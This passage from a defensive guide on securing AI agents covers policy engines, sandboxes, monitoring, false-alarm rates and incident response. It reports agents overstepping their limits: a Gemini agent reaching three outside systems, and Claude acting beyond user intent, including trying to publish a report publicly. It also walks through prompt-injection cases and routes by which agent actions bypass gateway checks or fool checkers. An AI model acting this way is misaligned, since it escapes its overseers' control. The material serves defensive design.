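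NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards could apply to agents, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. An organisation that builds an agent identity system now will probably have to rebuild parts of it.

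### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows why it matters who is behind a request. An attacker takes over a minor tool that has no right to approve payments, then uses carefully worded requests to get the procurement agent, which does have that right, to approve them. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Other agents that rely on its output then accept the result.

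The same guidance gives an example of an attack without a break-in. A company gives an agent broad write access to its computers so that it can install updates. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the employee has destroyed evidence they had no permission to alter.

In both stories, the affected system checks only whether the agent has permission. With delegation, the system can require both the agent and the person behind the request to have permission. The request to delete the logs then fails because the employee isn't allowed to delete them. The fraudulent payments also fail if the procurement agent has no standing access it could use instead.

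Delegation doesn't help when an attacker's text reaches the agent during a legitimate user's task. If a vendor's email misleads the agent while it works for the finance manager, the manager, the agent and the task token are all genuine, so every identity check passes. A further check has to compare the proposed action with the task.

### Three requests to a policy engine

A policy engine can make that comparison, as long as someone has written the task down as rules. AWS's engine uses Cedar, an open-source language for such rules. Each request to the engine contains the identity of the actor, the action, the thing it affects, and relevant circumstances such as the amount. Three rules for the invoice agent might look like this, in simplified form:

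```
PERMIT  invoice-agent  pay            when invoice status = approved
FORBID  invoice-agent  pay            when amount > $10,000
FORBID  invoice-agent  sign-contract
```

The engine tests every rule against every request. According to Cedar's documentation, it allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, and refuses it otherwise.

| Request from the agent | Rules that apply | Decision |
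|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved invoice for $4,200 | The permit | Allow |
| Pay an approved invoice for $14,000 | The permit and the spending limit | Refuse, because a forbid overrides a permit |
| Renew the document-signing contract for $900 | The ban on signing contracts | Refuse |

The agent might also attempt the renewal as a plain payment to the vendor. The ban on contracts wouldn't apply to that request, but the permit wouldn't either, because there is no approved invoice. The engine would deny the request under a principle called default-deny, which forbids anything that no rule permits.

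The ban on contracts is therefore redundant for now, but it protects against a colleague who later adds a careless permit. Because a forbid overrides any permit, operators can also use a single rule that forbids everything as an emergency stop. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that the engine refuses by default, that a forbid always overrides a permit and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof covers only the engine, and a company can still write bad rules for it.

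Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". If the company wants someone to review the $14,000 invoice, other software has to turn the denial into a request for approval.

A rule is also limited by the facts available to the engine. The permit above depends on the invoice's status, which Cedar can use if the application supplies it. AWS's *Schema constraints* shows that rules at its gateway, the relay between agents and their tools, can refer only to the caller's identity and the inputs of the current call, which the agent fills in. The engine there can compare the amount with the limit, but the payment system has to look up whether anyone approved the invoice. If a developer added an "approved" input for the agent to fill in, the model would again be making the decision.

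### Why default-deny matters

The SANS and AWS guide calls default-deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern in agent security. The main reason is that it makes omissions in the rules much easier to find. If a list of banned actions leaves out a harmful one, the agent can take that action, and nobody notices until it does damage. Under default-deny, an omission stops the agent from finishing some legitimate work, which is annoying but prompts its user to complain.

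Default-deny still depends on narrow permits, and people are tempted to write broad ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI building not security for AI buildings* describes its writer's habit of starting with administrator access and trimming it later. The article also describes an AWS tool that generates permissions from a program's code, but AWS warns that the tool prioritises working software over minimal access. Permits also go out of date, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an incomplete or outdated list of allowed actions can give an agent more access than intended.

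### Sandboxes and limits on outbound traffic

A policy engine at the gateway allows or blocks tool calls, but an agent that can run commands on a computer doesn't need a tool call to change a file or contact a website. A sandbox around the live agent restricts the files and programs it can use, and network rules restrict the destinations it can contact. OpenAI warns that an agent that can run commands and has unrestricted outbound traffic can bypass higher-level controls.

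OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Company rules on packages and code changes should block both actions, and limits on outbound traffic help contain the attempt. For this task, the agent is authorized to propose a fix but not to merge one. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach the live product.

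Sandboxes differ in strength. Containers are lightweight sandboxes that share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Wallsten reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines for this reason. AWS runs agents in small virtual machines, and its engineers have mathematically verified key parts of the software that manages these machines.

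Separating agents from each other also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe another scenario in which an attacker gets into a customer support agent through a scheduling component, then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Their guidance recommends placing high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs.

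In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes an incident with an agent based on Google's Gemini. During a cybersecurity exercise, a faulty setting left the agent connected to the internet, and it got into three outside systems before recognising its mistake and stopping. Assaraf lists the controls missing outside the model, including network isolation and a list of permitted targets. The incident supports the case for external limits, which an agent can't argue its way past, but it also shows that people can misconfigure them. The organisers had intended to confine the agent, and in the end the model's own judgement stopped it.

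### Actions that never reach the check

A check governs only the actions that pass through it, even in the security box that AWS describes as comprehensive. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) examined how many actions do. It listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over the network, a command in a new process, or a job left with the computer's scheduler. It then worked out which of these paths would be checked under each of eight placements for controls, including having no control at all.

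| Placement of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway in front of networked tools | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct outbound traffic blocked | 1, and 1 more blocked |
| The same again, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3, and 1 more blocked |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 |
| The harness's permissions plus a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 |
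| Operating system kernel | 13 |

These counts exclude paths whose coverage depends on how an organisation has wired its system. Five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel, including scheduled jobs and background processes that keep running after the tool call has ended. Combining those controls doesn't help, because an extra control on the same route can provide more information about an action but doesn't cover actions that take another route.

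A kernel-level control can record that a program opened a file or connected to the payment system, but not which tool the agent called or how much it tried to pay. The control therefore can't enforce a $10,000 payment limit. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the predictions with real products. They ran a fixed script of 15 actions through an agent's harness, with no model involved, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its record with each control's own log. Together, the harness's permissions and Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and accessing credentials.

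ActPlane, a product that enforces rules in the kernel, did almost the reverse. It missed all seven tool calls and checked seven of the other eight actions. A kernel control could in principle cover 13 paths, but ActPlane covered fewer because a product checks only the kernel events its developers have chosen to intercept. On these figures, the two set-ups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The researchers didn't test that pairing, though they recommend such combinations.

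The script exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table is based on analysis. Even so, the results count against relying on a gateway alone to contain an agent. Gateways were the largest group of products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, and they have the narrowest coverage. Blocking direct outbound traffic stopped both of the script's direct network actions, which is good evidence for pairing a gateway with network limits.

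The study measured only coverage, so an action counted as checked even if a bad rule would have let it through. There is little evidence on how well policy checks resist determined attackers. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published test in which the attack adapted to a policy-based defence. The defence, Progent, withstood the attack, but the test used a single attack template. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents software that separates what a model proposes from what the host program authorises, but claims no formal guarantee that the software is safe.

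### Permitted actions with an unauthorised result

Even complete coverage wouldn't stop an agent from combining permitted actions into something nobody authorised. The invoice agent is allowed to read the company's ledger to match payments to orders, and to email vendors with questions about invoices. It could therefore email the ledger to a vendor without breaking any rule. Similarly, a $10,000 limit on each payment doesn't stop it from splitting a $14,000 purchase into two payments of $7,000.

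Most simple rules can't detect this, because they consider one request at a time. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that each rule depends only on the current request and never refers to other rules. When the email request arrives, the engine has no record of the ledger. New combinations can also appear without anyone deciding to allow them. OpenAI points out that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and recommends blocking any new ability until its owner has reviewed it.

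Defenders of external limits have three replies. The first is to use several checkpoints. AWS combines default-deny at the gateway with human approval for high-risk changes, and limits request rates at both the gateway and each tool. Rate limits help against repeated actions, such as a run of small payments, but they wouldn't stop a single email with the ledger attached.

Rules on data flow would catch that email. CaMeL's labels are one version, and Toyoda and colleagues describe others that work as separate policy languages. AgentFlow's rules track where data came from as it moves through the system, so a rule can block any outside email that contains ledger data. Progent can narrow an agent's permissions during a task, so a company could withdraw access to outside email once the agent has opened the ledger. But most of these systems run their checks inside the agent's own process, so they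 have the same gaps that guardscope found there.

The most convincing reply is to put the control at the affected system. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment system that keeps a running total for each order will refuse the second $7,000 whether the request came through the gateway or from a forgotten background process, because money can't move without the payment system. A control there deals with both weaknesses, at least for payments.

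An organisation can enforce a limit at the system an action affects only if it owns that system. A leaked ledger ends up in a mailbox the organisation does not control, so its last chance to stop the leak is at its own mail server or network boundary. Data theft is therefore harder to prevent with external limits than overspending is, which strengthens the case for never giving one agent both the ledger and a way to send it out.

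### Blocked work and the upkeep of rules

External limits prevent agents from doing some of the work the organisation wanted them to do. Assaraf says that requiring human approval for every action on live systems is the rule that becomes too strict fastest. Agents under it couldn't carry out basic diagnosis and were nearly useless during outages. Assaraf prefers to let read-only queries within an approved scope run automatically, check reversible changes more closely, and require approval for changes that are irreversible or could do widespread harm. OpenAI adds that operators should be able to see which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

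Even short rules must be written carefully. AWS's own example for Cedar requires refunds to be $500 or less, but the rule beside it allows only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. That mistake is harmless and easy to find, but the same mistake in a rule about deleting records might not be.

A rule can also fail without blocking anything. If a Cedar rule produces an error, the engine skips it and decides using the others. Suppose an update to the payment tool renames the "amount" field to "total". The $10,000 limit still refers to "amount", so it produces an error and the engine skips it. The permit for approved invoices still applies, so the $14,000 payment now goes through.

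Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because otherwise a mistake in the 101st rule could shut down an application that had worked well with the first 100. Applications can instead inspect the errors and refuse the request, which seems right for payments. AWS's gateway reduces the risk by checking rules against a list of each tool's inputs, but somebody still has to recheck the rules when a tool changes.

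The number of rules also grows quickly. Ten agents with access to twenty tools make 200 pairings, each of which might need its own limits. AWS recommends a central gateway so that teams don't have to manage every pairing separately. Its development guidance also recommends involving the company's identity specialists in defining permissions, at a level of detail that doesn't overburden developers. AWS software can translate plain English into Cedar. For example, a manager can write that users with payment rights may transfer less than $10,000, and the software produces the rule. Someone who can read Cedar should review the result, because the system will strictly enforce the rule even if the translation is wrong.

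AWS expects that specialised agents may eventually take over some of these decisions, because they could weigh context that people struggle to express in rules. This would reduce the work of maintaining the rules, but it would return the decisions to a model that can be persuaded, which AWS wants to avoid. OpenAI accepts a reviewing model in an advisory role, where it can notice an ambiguous case and recommend escalation, but holds that it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

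## The case for continuous monitoring and response

A rule in a policy engine covers only the situations its author thought of. Advocates of monitoring point out that agents keep meeting unforeseen ones, as the invoice agent did when it found the lapsing subscription. If nobody can list those situations beforehand, people and tools have to watch what the agent does and step in when it goes wrong.

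Agents also change after their release. Their tools gain functions, their data changes daily and suppliers replace their models. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post by Rittenhouse, argues that one-time assessments are no longer enough, because agents' behaviour shifts as they interact with users, data and tools. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, which covers a product launch by the security company Sysdig, adds that agents may gain skills and connections in the middle of a task, so an agent checked in the morning may be different by the afternoon. AWS and Sysdig both sell monitoring tools, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which don't, also call for continuous monitoring.

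A misused agent is also hard to recognise as an attacker. Many security alerts depend on signs of a break-in, such as a known attack pattern or a sudden burst of traffic, but an agent misled by a vendor's email signs in properly and uses tools it is allowed to use. Rittenhouse told a conference in 2025 that such an agent "really does look like a potential insider threat", according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*. Companies guard against dishonest employees partly by limiting their access, but accountants need access to the accounts, so companies also audit what accountants do with it.

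### What the harness, the gateway and the operating system record

Telemetry about an agent comes mainly from its harness, from the gateway in front of its tools, and from the operating system of the machine it runs on. Suppose the invoice agent emails the company's ledger to a stranger. Each source would hold a different part of the story:

| Source | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
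| Harness | The clerk's request, the agent's stated reason for the email, and the call to the email tool | Whatever the tool's code or a background process did next |
| Gateway | The call, the authority behind it, the recipient, and the decision to allow it | The reason, and any action that took another route |
| Operating system | The program that opened the ledger file and then connected to the mail server | The request behind it |

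The harness is the best source of information about an agent's purpose, but its log includes the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, calls that account useful context but not evidence, because an agent can misreport a tool call but can't rewrite its interactions with the system. Early data from Sysdig's product show about seven operating-system processes for every action in an agent's log.

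The operating system's record can show that a program opened a file, but not whether the user's request called for it. *AgentSight* (2025) describes this as a "semantic gap" between a request in plain language and the low-level events that follow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend comparing stated intentions with observed behaviour, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. A mismatch in either comparison is enough reason to investigate.

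Matching harness logs to system logs is hardest when an action takes effect later. An agent might create a job that the computer's scheduler runs an hour later, after the agent's own process has ended. The harness log then shows the job's creation and the system log shows an unexplained network connection, but nothing links the two entries. To link them, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model a label, which the kernel passes on to the processes, files and network connections that result.

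In one demonstration, the labels traced a scheduled job's network connection back to the request that had created the job. In another, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file, and the file's label linked it to a later session that read and obeyed the instruction. The software slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often their labels go missing or spread to unrelated events. Such spreading is much the same danger as the label explosion that affects designs like CaMeL.

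### The minimum record and its privacy cost

An investigator who finds a wrong payment has to get from the money back to a person. OpenAI's guide lists the minimum to collect: who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the relevant context, the action and its destination, any approvals and policy decisions, and the result. For one payment by the invoice agent, the record might look like this:

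```
person      accounts clerk 27
agent       invoice-agent, version 14
task        T-3081, pay today's approved invoices
context     invoice 5567 (reference only)
action      pay $4,200 to vendor 118
decision    allowed, no approval required
result      payment 88213 completed
```

If every other security log also includes the task number, an investigator can collect everything that happened under T-3081. If the agent passed work to other agents, each handover needs its own entry. The trade publication SC Media proposes testing whether the organisation can trace any credential an agent is using back through these handovers to a person within two minutes. Without a record of the handovers, responders may shut down the wrong identity.

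Standard software covers only part of this record. OpenTelemetry's draft standard for agent telemetry, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation and the model. TinyFish's commentary *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that such fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. An organisation has to add the authoriser and the limits to the record itself.

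Investigators also want to know why the agent acted. SC Media warns against requiring the model's internal reasoning as evidence, because most products don't expose it. It suggests a decision trace instead, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back. This trace is usually enough to find the step where the error occurred and the input that caused it.

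Advice differs on how much content to keep. Help Net Security reports that the SANS and AWS guide recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so investigators can reconstruct each decision. OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions but minimising or redacting the content, because prompts and context can create privacy obligations. OpenTelemetry's draft leaves out message content and system instructions unless someone opts in.

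A full record of the invoice agent's work would copy vendors' bank details and correspondence into a second store that attackers would also want to reach, and unalterable storage would make it hard to delete someone's data later. But if the company keeps only a reference to a malicious email and the sender or the agent then deletes the email, nobody can find out what misled the agent. One compromise is to leave the documents in their original system, under its access rules, and prevent their deletion for a few months.

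The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' long chains of reasoning also produce large, repetitive logs that are difficult to extract meaningful information from. They recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

### Rules, baselines and a second model

The simplest way to search this telemetry is with rules. SC Media suggests alerts for an agent that calls a tool outside its task, uses a credential from an unexpected place, or makes more onward calls than its delegation allows. These rules have the same weakness as those in a policy engine, but they can be broader because a mistaken alert doesn't block work. If they are too broad, though, analysts get worn out reviewing alerts about unusual but legitimate activity.

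The rules also require a record of what each agent should be doing, which SC Media concedes most organisations don't have. It suggests starting with a manual inventory of the agents in high-consequence work, including each agent's owner and the tools it may call.

Behavioural monitoring software learns how an agent normally behaves, such as how many records it reads in an hour, and raises an alert when the agent departs from that baseline. Nobody has to specify in advance what the agent should do. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. In ten test environments, baselines for how much data each user or program read from each table at each hour of the day detected 29 of 39 data thefts with no added false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups. A more complex model of event sequences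 produced 1,425 false alarms a day before triage.

Companies can't use their existing baselines of employee behavior to monitor agents, according to the SANS and AWS guide. A tool built to monitor people flags a coding agent that starts many processes at once, even though the agent is working as intended. The guide recommends starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Those agents therefore run for a month without tuned detection, which amounts to three million actions at 100,000 a day. If someone misuses an agent during that month, the software may also include the misuse in its baseline of normal behavior.

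An organisation can reduce this exposure by keeping the agent's permissions very narrow for the first month, since a default-deny policy works without a baseline. The exposure returns whenever the agent changes enough to make the old baseline useless. AWS recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents evolve, but a baseline that adapts automatically may also adjust to a slow drift into bad behaviour.

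Some misuse doesn't look unusual. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that employees run without approval, compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script in the same way. Rules based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. Because the agent does what its user asked, with the user's own rights, the paper argues that monitoring should check whether the organisation authorised the agent. Monitoring can establish this from a record of the person, the agent and the task, but not from behaviour alone.

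A second model can check an agent's actions against the user's plain-language request. OpenAI uses one to monitor its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that this monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of the session ending, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and passes suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI's monitor reads the agents' internal reasoning as well as their tool calls. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the opposite choice for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision,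 and removes tool results because they can contain attackers' instructions.

The two approaches catch different failures. Checking actions against rules can catch an agent that hides its reasoning, and reading the reasoning can catch one whose actions look harmless. Anthropic considers the approaches complementary.

### One harmful action in 100,000

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms, whatever method it uses. In a hypothetical organisation, agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

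- True alarms: 1 × 90% = 0.9 a day
- False alarms: 99,999 × 0.1% = about 100 a day

There are 111 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm has less than a 1% chance of being real. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes. At five minutes each, 100 false alarms a day would take more than eight hours.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely helps, because a detector that caught all of them would still produce 100 false alarms for each true one. Checking fewer actions helps more. If only 2,000 of the day's actions could move money or send data outside the company, a detector that examined only those would raise about two false alarms a day, though it would miss any harm among the other 98,000. Claude Code similarly skips the checking model for file reads and for edits inside the project. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* suggests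 another remedy for its noisy sequence model, which is to act on one detector's alarm only if another detector also raises one.

Anthropic's detector checks actions in two passes. Anthropic reports that the quick first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. A slower second pass, in which the model reasons about the flagged actions, reduced that to 0.4%. At 100,000 harmless actions a day, that rate would still produce 400 false alarms.

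The second pass also made the checker miss more. Anthropic tested the checker on 52 cases in which Claude had done, or tried to do, more than its user wanted. The first pass missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. The sample is small, but the mistakes came from real use rather than test attacks.

Anthropic can tolerate this rate of false alarms because most of them don't reach a person. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Alarms that interrupt people do much more harm. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts every software build will lose its users' trust within a day.

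### Automatic suspension

Agents can do a lot of damage before an analyst reads an alert, so the SANS and AWS guide recommends circuit breakers. These suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. According to the guide, an agent won't stop to reconsider when it sees a warning, as a person might.

The threshold matters because a breaker that tripped on every alarm in the illustration would suspend agents about 100 times a day, almost always because of false alarms. Claude Code instead stops the model after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false refusals in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. They will be more common in practice, because an agent that meets a mistaken refusal may try something similar next.

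The harm a wrong suspension does also depends on how much it stops. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to small containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to human judgement. AWS also proposes tiers, with immediate containment for some behaviours and escalation for others. For the invoice agent, software might withdraw the email tool at the first sign of a leak but leave a person to decide whether to halt all payments, since vendors are waiting for their money.

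### An incident with the invoice agent

Suppose a vendor's email misleads the invoice agent at 10:00. The agent emails part of the ledger to an outside address, saves a note in its memory that the vendor's bank account has changed, and queues three payments to the new account. At 10:10 an alert fires because the agent has never emailed so much data before. OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn.

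To stop the agent, responders have to halt its running task and revoke its credentials. After they halt the task, another service or a background process may still hold a valid token and keep using it. Revoking the credentials doesn't stop work already under way, such as the three queued payments that the payment system has accepted, so responders need to freeze that queue separately.

Revoking an agent's access can be slow because of the way many tokens work. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains how they work in Microsoft's identity service. A token contains its own permissions and expiry time, with a signature to prove that they are genuine. The system that receives the token checks these itself and doesn't normally contact the issuer. If the company withdraws the agent's access at 10:10, a token issued at 10:00 therefore keeps working until it expires.

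Access tokens last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Continuous access evaluation lets participating services learn of events such as account deletion and cut off access before a token expires. Because these services don't rely on expiry to end access, their tokens can last up to 28 hours. Graslie notes in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that news of a revocation can still take about 15 minutes to spread.

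How much this matters depends on the agent's speed. Suppose the invoice agent makes 30 calls a minute. Responders halt it at 10:10, revoke its access and block new credentials, but something else holds a copy of its latest token and keeps making calls at the same rate.

| Type of token | Calls before the halt | Further calls possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, renewed just before the halt | 300 | 150 | 450 |
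| One hour, issued at 10:00, no early revocation | 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 28 hours, revocation takes 15 minutes | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| 28 hours, issued at 10:00, revocation fails | 300 | 50,100 | 50,400 |

A company that halts the agent and assumes the incident is over could miss most of the damage. The last row should be rare, because Graslie says that clients that can't handle revocation keep the one-hour token. But Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that not all applications and clients respond to these events, so it is worth testing the ones an agent uses. The mechanism has also had to cover software as well as people. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post about instant revocation for service principals, the identities that programs use.

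Containment keeps the incident from spreading. The SANS and AWS guide recommends acting on four layers at once: revoke credentials and suspend sessions; block outgoing traffic; disable tools and freeze the agent's state; and restrict data while increasing logging. OpenAI prefers to remove only the narrowest risky capability so that useful work can continue. In the first minutes, the broad response seems safer for an agent that handles money, because nobody yet knows what else it has done. Once responders know from the records which tools it used, they can restore some access.

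They should also save the evidence before anyone restarts or cleans the system. Dehghantanha lists the logs, the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved and a snapshot of its memory. In this incident, the memory snapshot would contain the false note about the bank account.

### Reversing effects and repairing memory

Recovery begins with a list of what the agent changed and whether each change can be undone. The company can cancel the three payments if they are still in the queue. It can't recall the ledger, so it has to find out which vendors' details were in it and whom it must notify. SC Media also advises tracing what each change triggered automatically, because one altered record can set off processes in other systems before anyone notices. For deleted or damaged data, the SANS and AWS guide recommends backups that the agent's own credentials can't reach.

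The agent's memory needs repair as well. If the false note about the bank account stays there, a restarted agent with new credentials will make the same payment again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored item behind it, and repairing whatever the agent derived from that item. Responders might block the invoice agent's payments and delete the note, but leave a summary of vendor details that the agent wrote after reading the note. Restoring the whole memory from before 10:00 is simpler, but it also discards everything legitimate that the agent has saved since.

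Some monitoring and response can happen automatically. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into the agent's own loop. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on copying sensitive files into unprotected folders. After each step, the agent checks whether it has broken a relevant rule. If it has, it repairs the damage with its own tools, ends the original task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

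In tests on three kinds of agent, AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, and repair and prevention each succeeded more than 95% of the time. These results are promising for accidental mistakes. But the agent judges and repairs its own actions, so an attacker who has misled it may also have compromised its ability to detect the problem. The agent also has no tool that can recover a leaked ledger.

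### Restart conditions and drills

After repairing the damage, the team should prevent a repeat. Dehghantanha recommends finding and closing the route the attack took, then turning the incident into a regression test that the team runs on every new version of the agent. For the invoice agent, the test would present a similar email and confirm that no change of bank account takes effect without approval.

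OpenAI wants teams to write down, for every live deployment, who responds, how to stop the agent and the conditions for restarting it. Setting the restart conditions in advance is sensible, because invoices soon pile up when an invoice agent is idle, and its users will press for its return. Reasonable conditions here would be that the old tokens no longer work, the memory is clean, the new test passes and the agent's owner has signed off. The agent could then run without its email tool until the team is confident in the fix.

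A written plan may not work when someone first needs it, so OpenAI also recommends drills before giving an agent broad autonomy. It suggests rehearsing the response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In a useful drill, staff would halt a test agent, revoke its credentials and then try the old token on each system to see where it still works.

Responders also need to practice investigating. According to a SANS Institute checklist, they should be able to investigate 20,000 commands, and to combine tens of thousands of pieces of evidence into one timeline within days. At 30 calls a minute, the invoice agent would make 20,000 calls in about 11 hours.

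### Checks that hold an action before it completes

Monitoring acts after the fact. OpenAI reviews its coding agents' sessions after they end, and AIR checks each step only once it is complete. A fast response limits how much data leaks, but it can't recover data that has already leaked.

Some monitoring tools hold an action until they have checked it. Sysdig's product can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it before it completes, though customers usually start with alerts only. Claude Code's checker also runs before the action. Anthropic says the checker has stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

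The usual alternative is to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each worked through a coding session containing one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and testers in a mock project may care less than engineers whose own systems are at stake. But in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, which also suggests that they don't read them closely.

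A checker of this kind is almost an external limit, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a fixed rule. Anthropic instructs its checker to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The checker should therefore block the invoice agent's subscription renewal, since the clerk asked the agent only to pay approved invoices.

The checker's failures also come from its judgement. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise every destructive way of doing so. As with CaMeL, a vaguely worded request from the clerk might let the renewal through.

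Attackers can exploit such errors. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention, these reviews will work only if they are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

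## The case for matching controls to autonomy

Advocates of matching controls to autonomy think each of the other three positions is right about some agents. A fixed plan suits an agent that files expenses, but not one that investigates a crashed server. A person can approve five contracts a week, but not 5,000 database queries a day. An organisation should therefore decide how much freedom an agent needs, then choose a mix of design, external limits and monitoring to suit. The mix should change whenever the agent gains or loses freedom.

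### Agency without autonomy, and the reverse

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a framework for choosing an agent's controls, distinguishes agency, the range of actions an agent is permitted to take, from autonomy, its freedom to act without human involvement. AWS holds that agency calls for boundaries and permissions, while autonomy calls for oversight.

An agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. The invoice agent would have high agency and low autonomy if it could pay bills, sign contracts and edit the vendor register, but a clerk had to approve every action. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) describes a bank's fraud monitor with low agency and high autonomy. It analyses millions of transactions a day and starts its own investigations, but it can't block a payment or change an account. It can only flag cases for people to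 review.

These two agents can go wrong in different ways. The first agent's safety depends on how closely the clerk pays attention. The fraud monitor can't move money, but it reads customers' records all day and nobody approves its queries. Huang would cap those queries at 100,000 an hour and raise an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records.

A model's capability does not determine how much autonomy it should have. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also defines five levels, based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for the agent's actions.

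### The calendar agent at four levels

AWS's framework has four levels, called scopes. AWS illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

1. **Scope 1, no agency.** A user asks for a meeting time. The agent searches the calendars and suggests a slot, and the user books it by hand.
2. **Scope 2, prescribed agency.** The agent also offers to send the invitation, but does so only after the user approves.
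3. **Scope 3, supervised agency.** The user asks for a meeting, and the agent books the best slot without checking back.
4. **Scope 4, full agency.** Nobody asks for a meeting. After a video call, another agent summarises the discussion, and the calendar agent finds in the summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday. It picks a slot and books it.

AWS lists the controls for each scope under six headings, such as identity and logging. Sorted instead into application controls, external limits and operational controls, these are the main additions at each scope:

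| Scope | Application controls | External limits | Operational controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed workflow, with checks on the data passed between steps | Read-only permissions, isolated processes, fixed quotas | Activity logs that compare expected with actual steps |
| 2 | An approval step, and a way for the agent to ask questions | A gateway that holds each change until a verified person approves it; approvals that expire | Records of every recommendation and decision; training for approvers |
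| 3 | Boundaries set at the start of each task | A separate identity for the agent, temporary privileges, sandboxed tools | Live monitoring, behavioural baselines, a kill switch |
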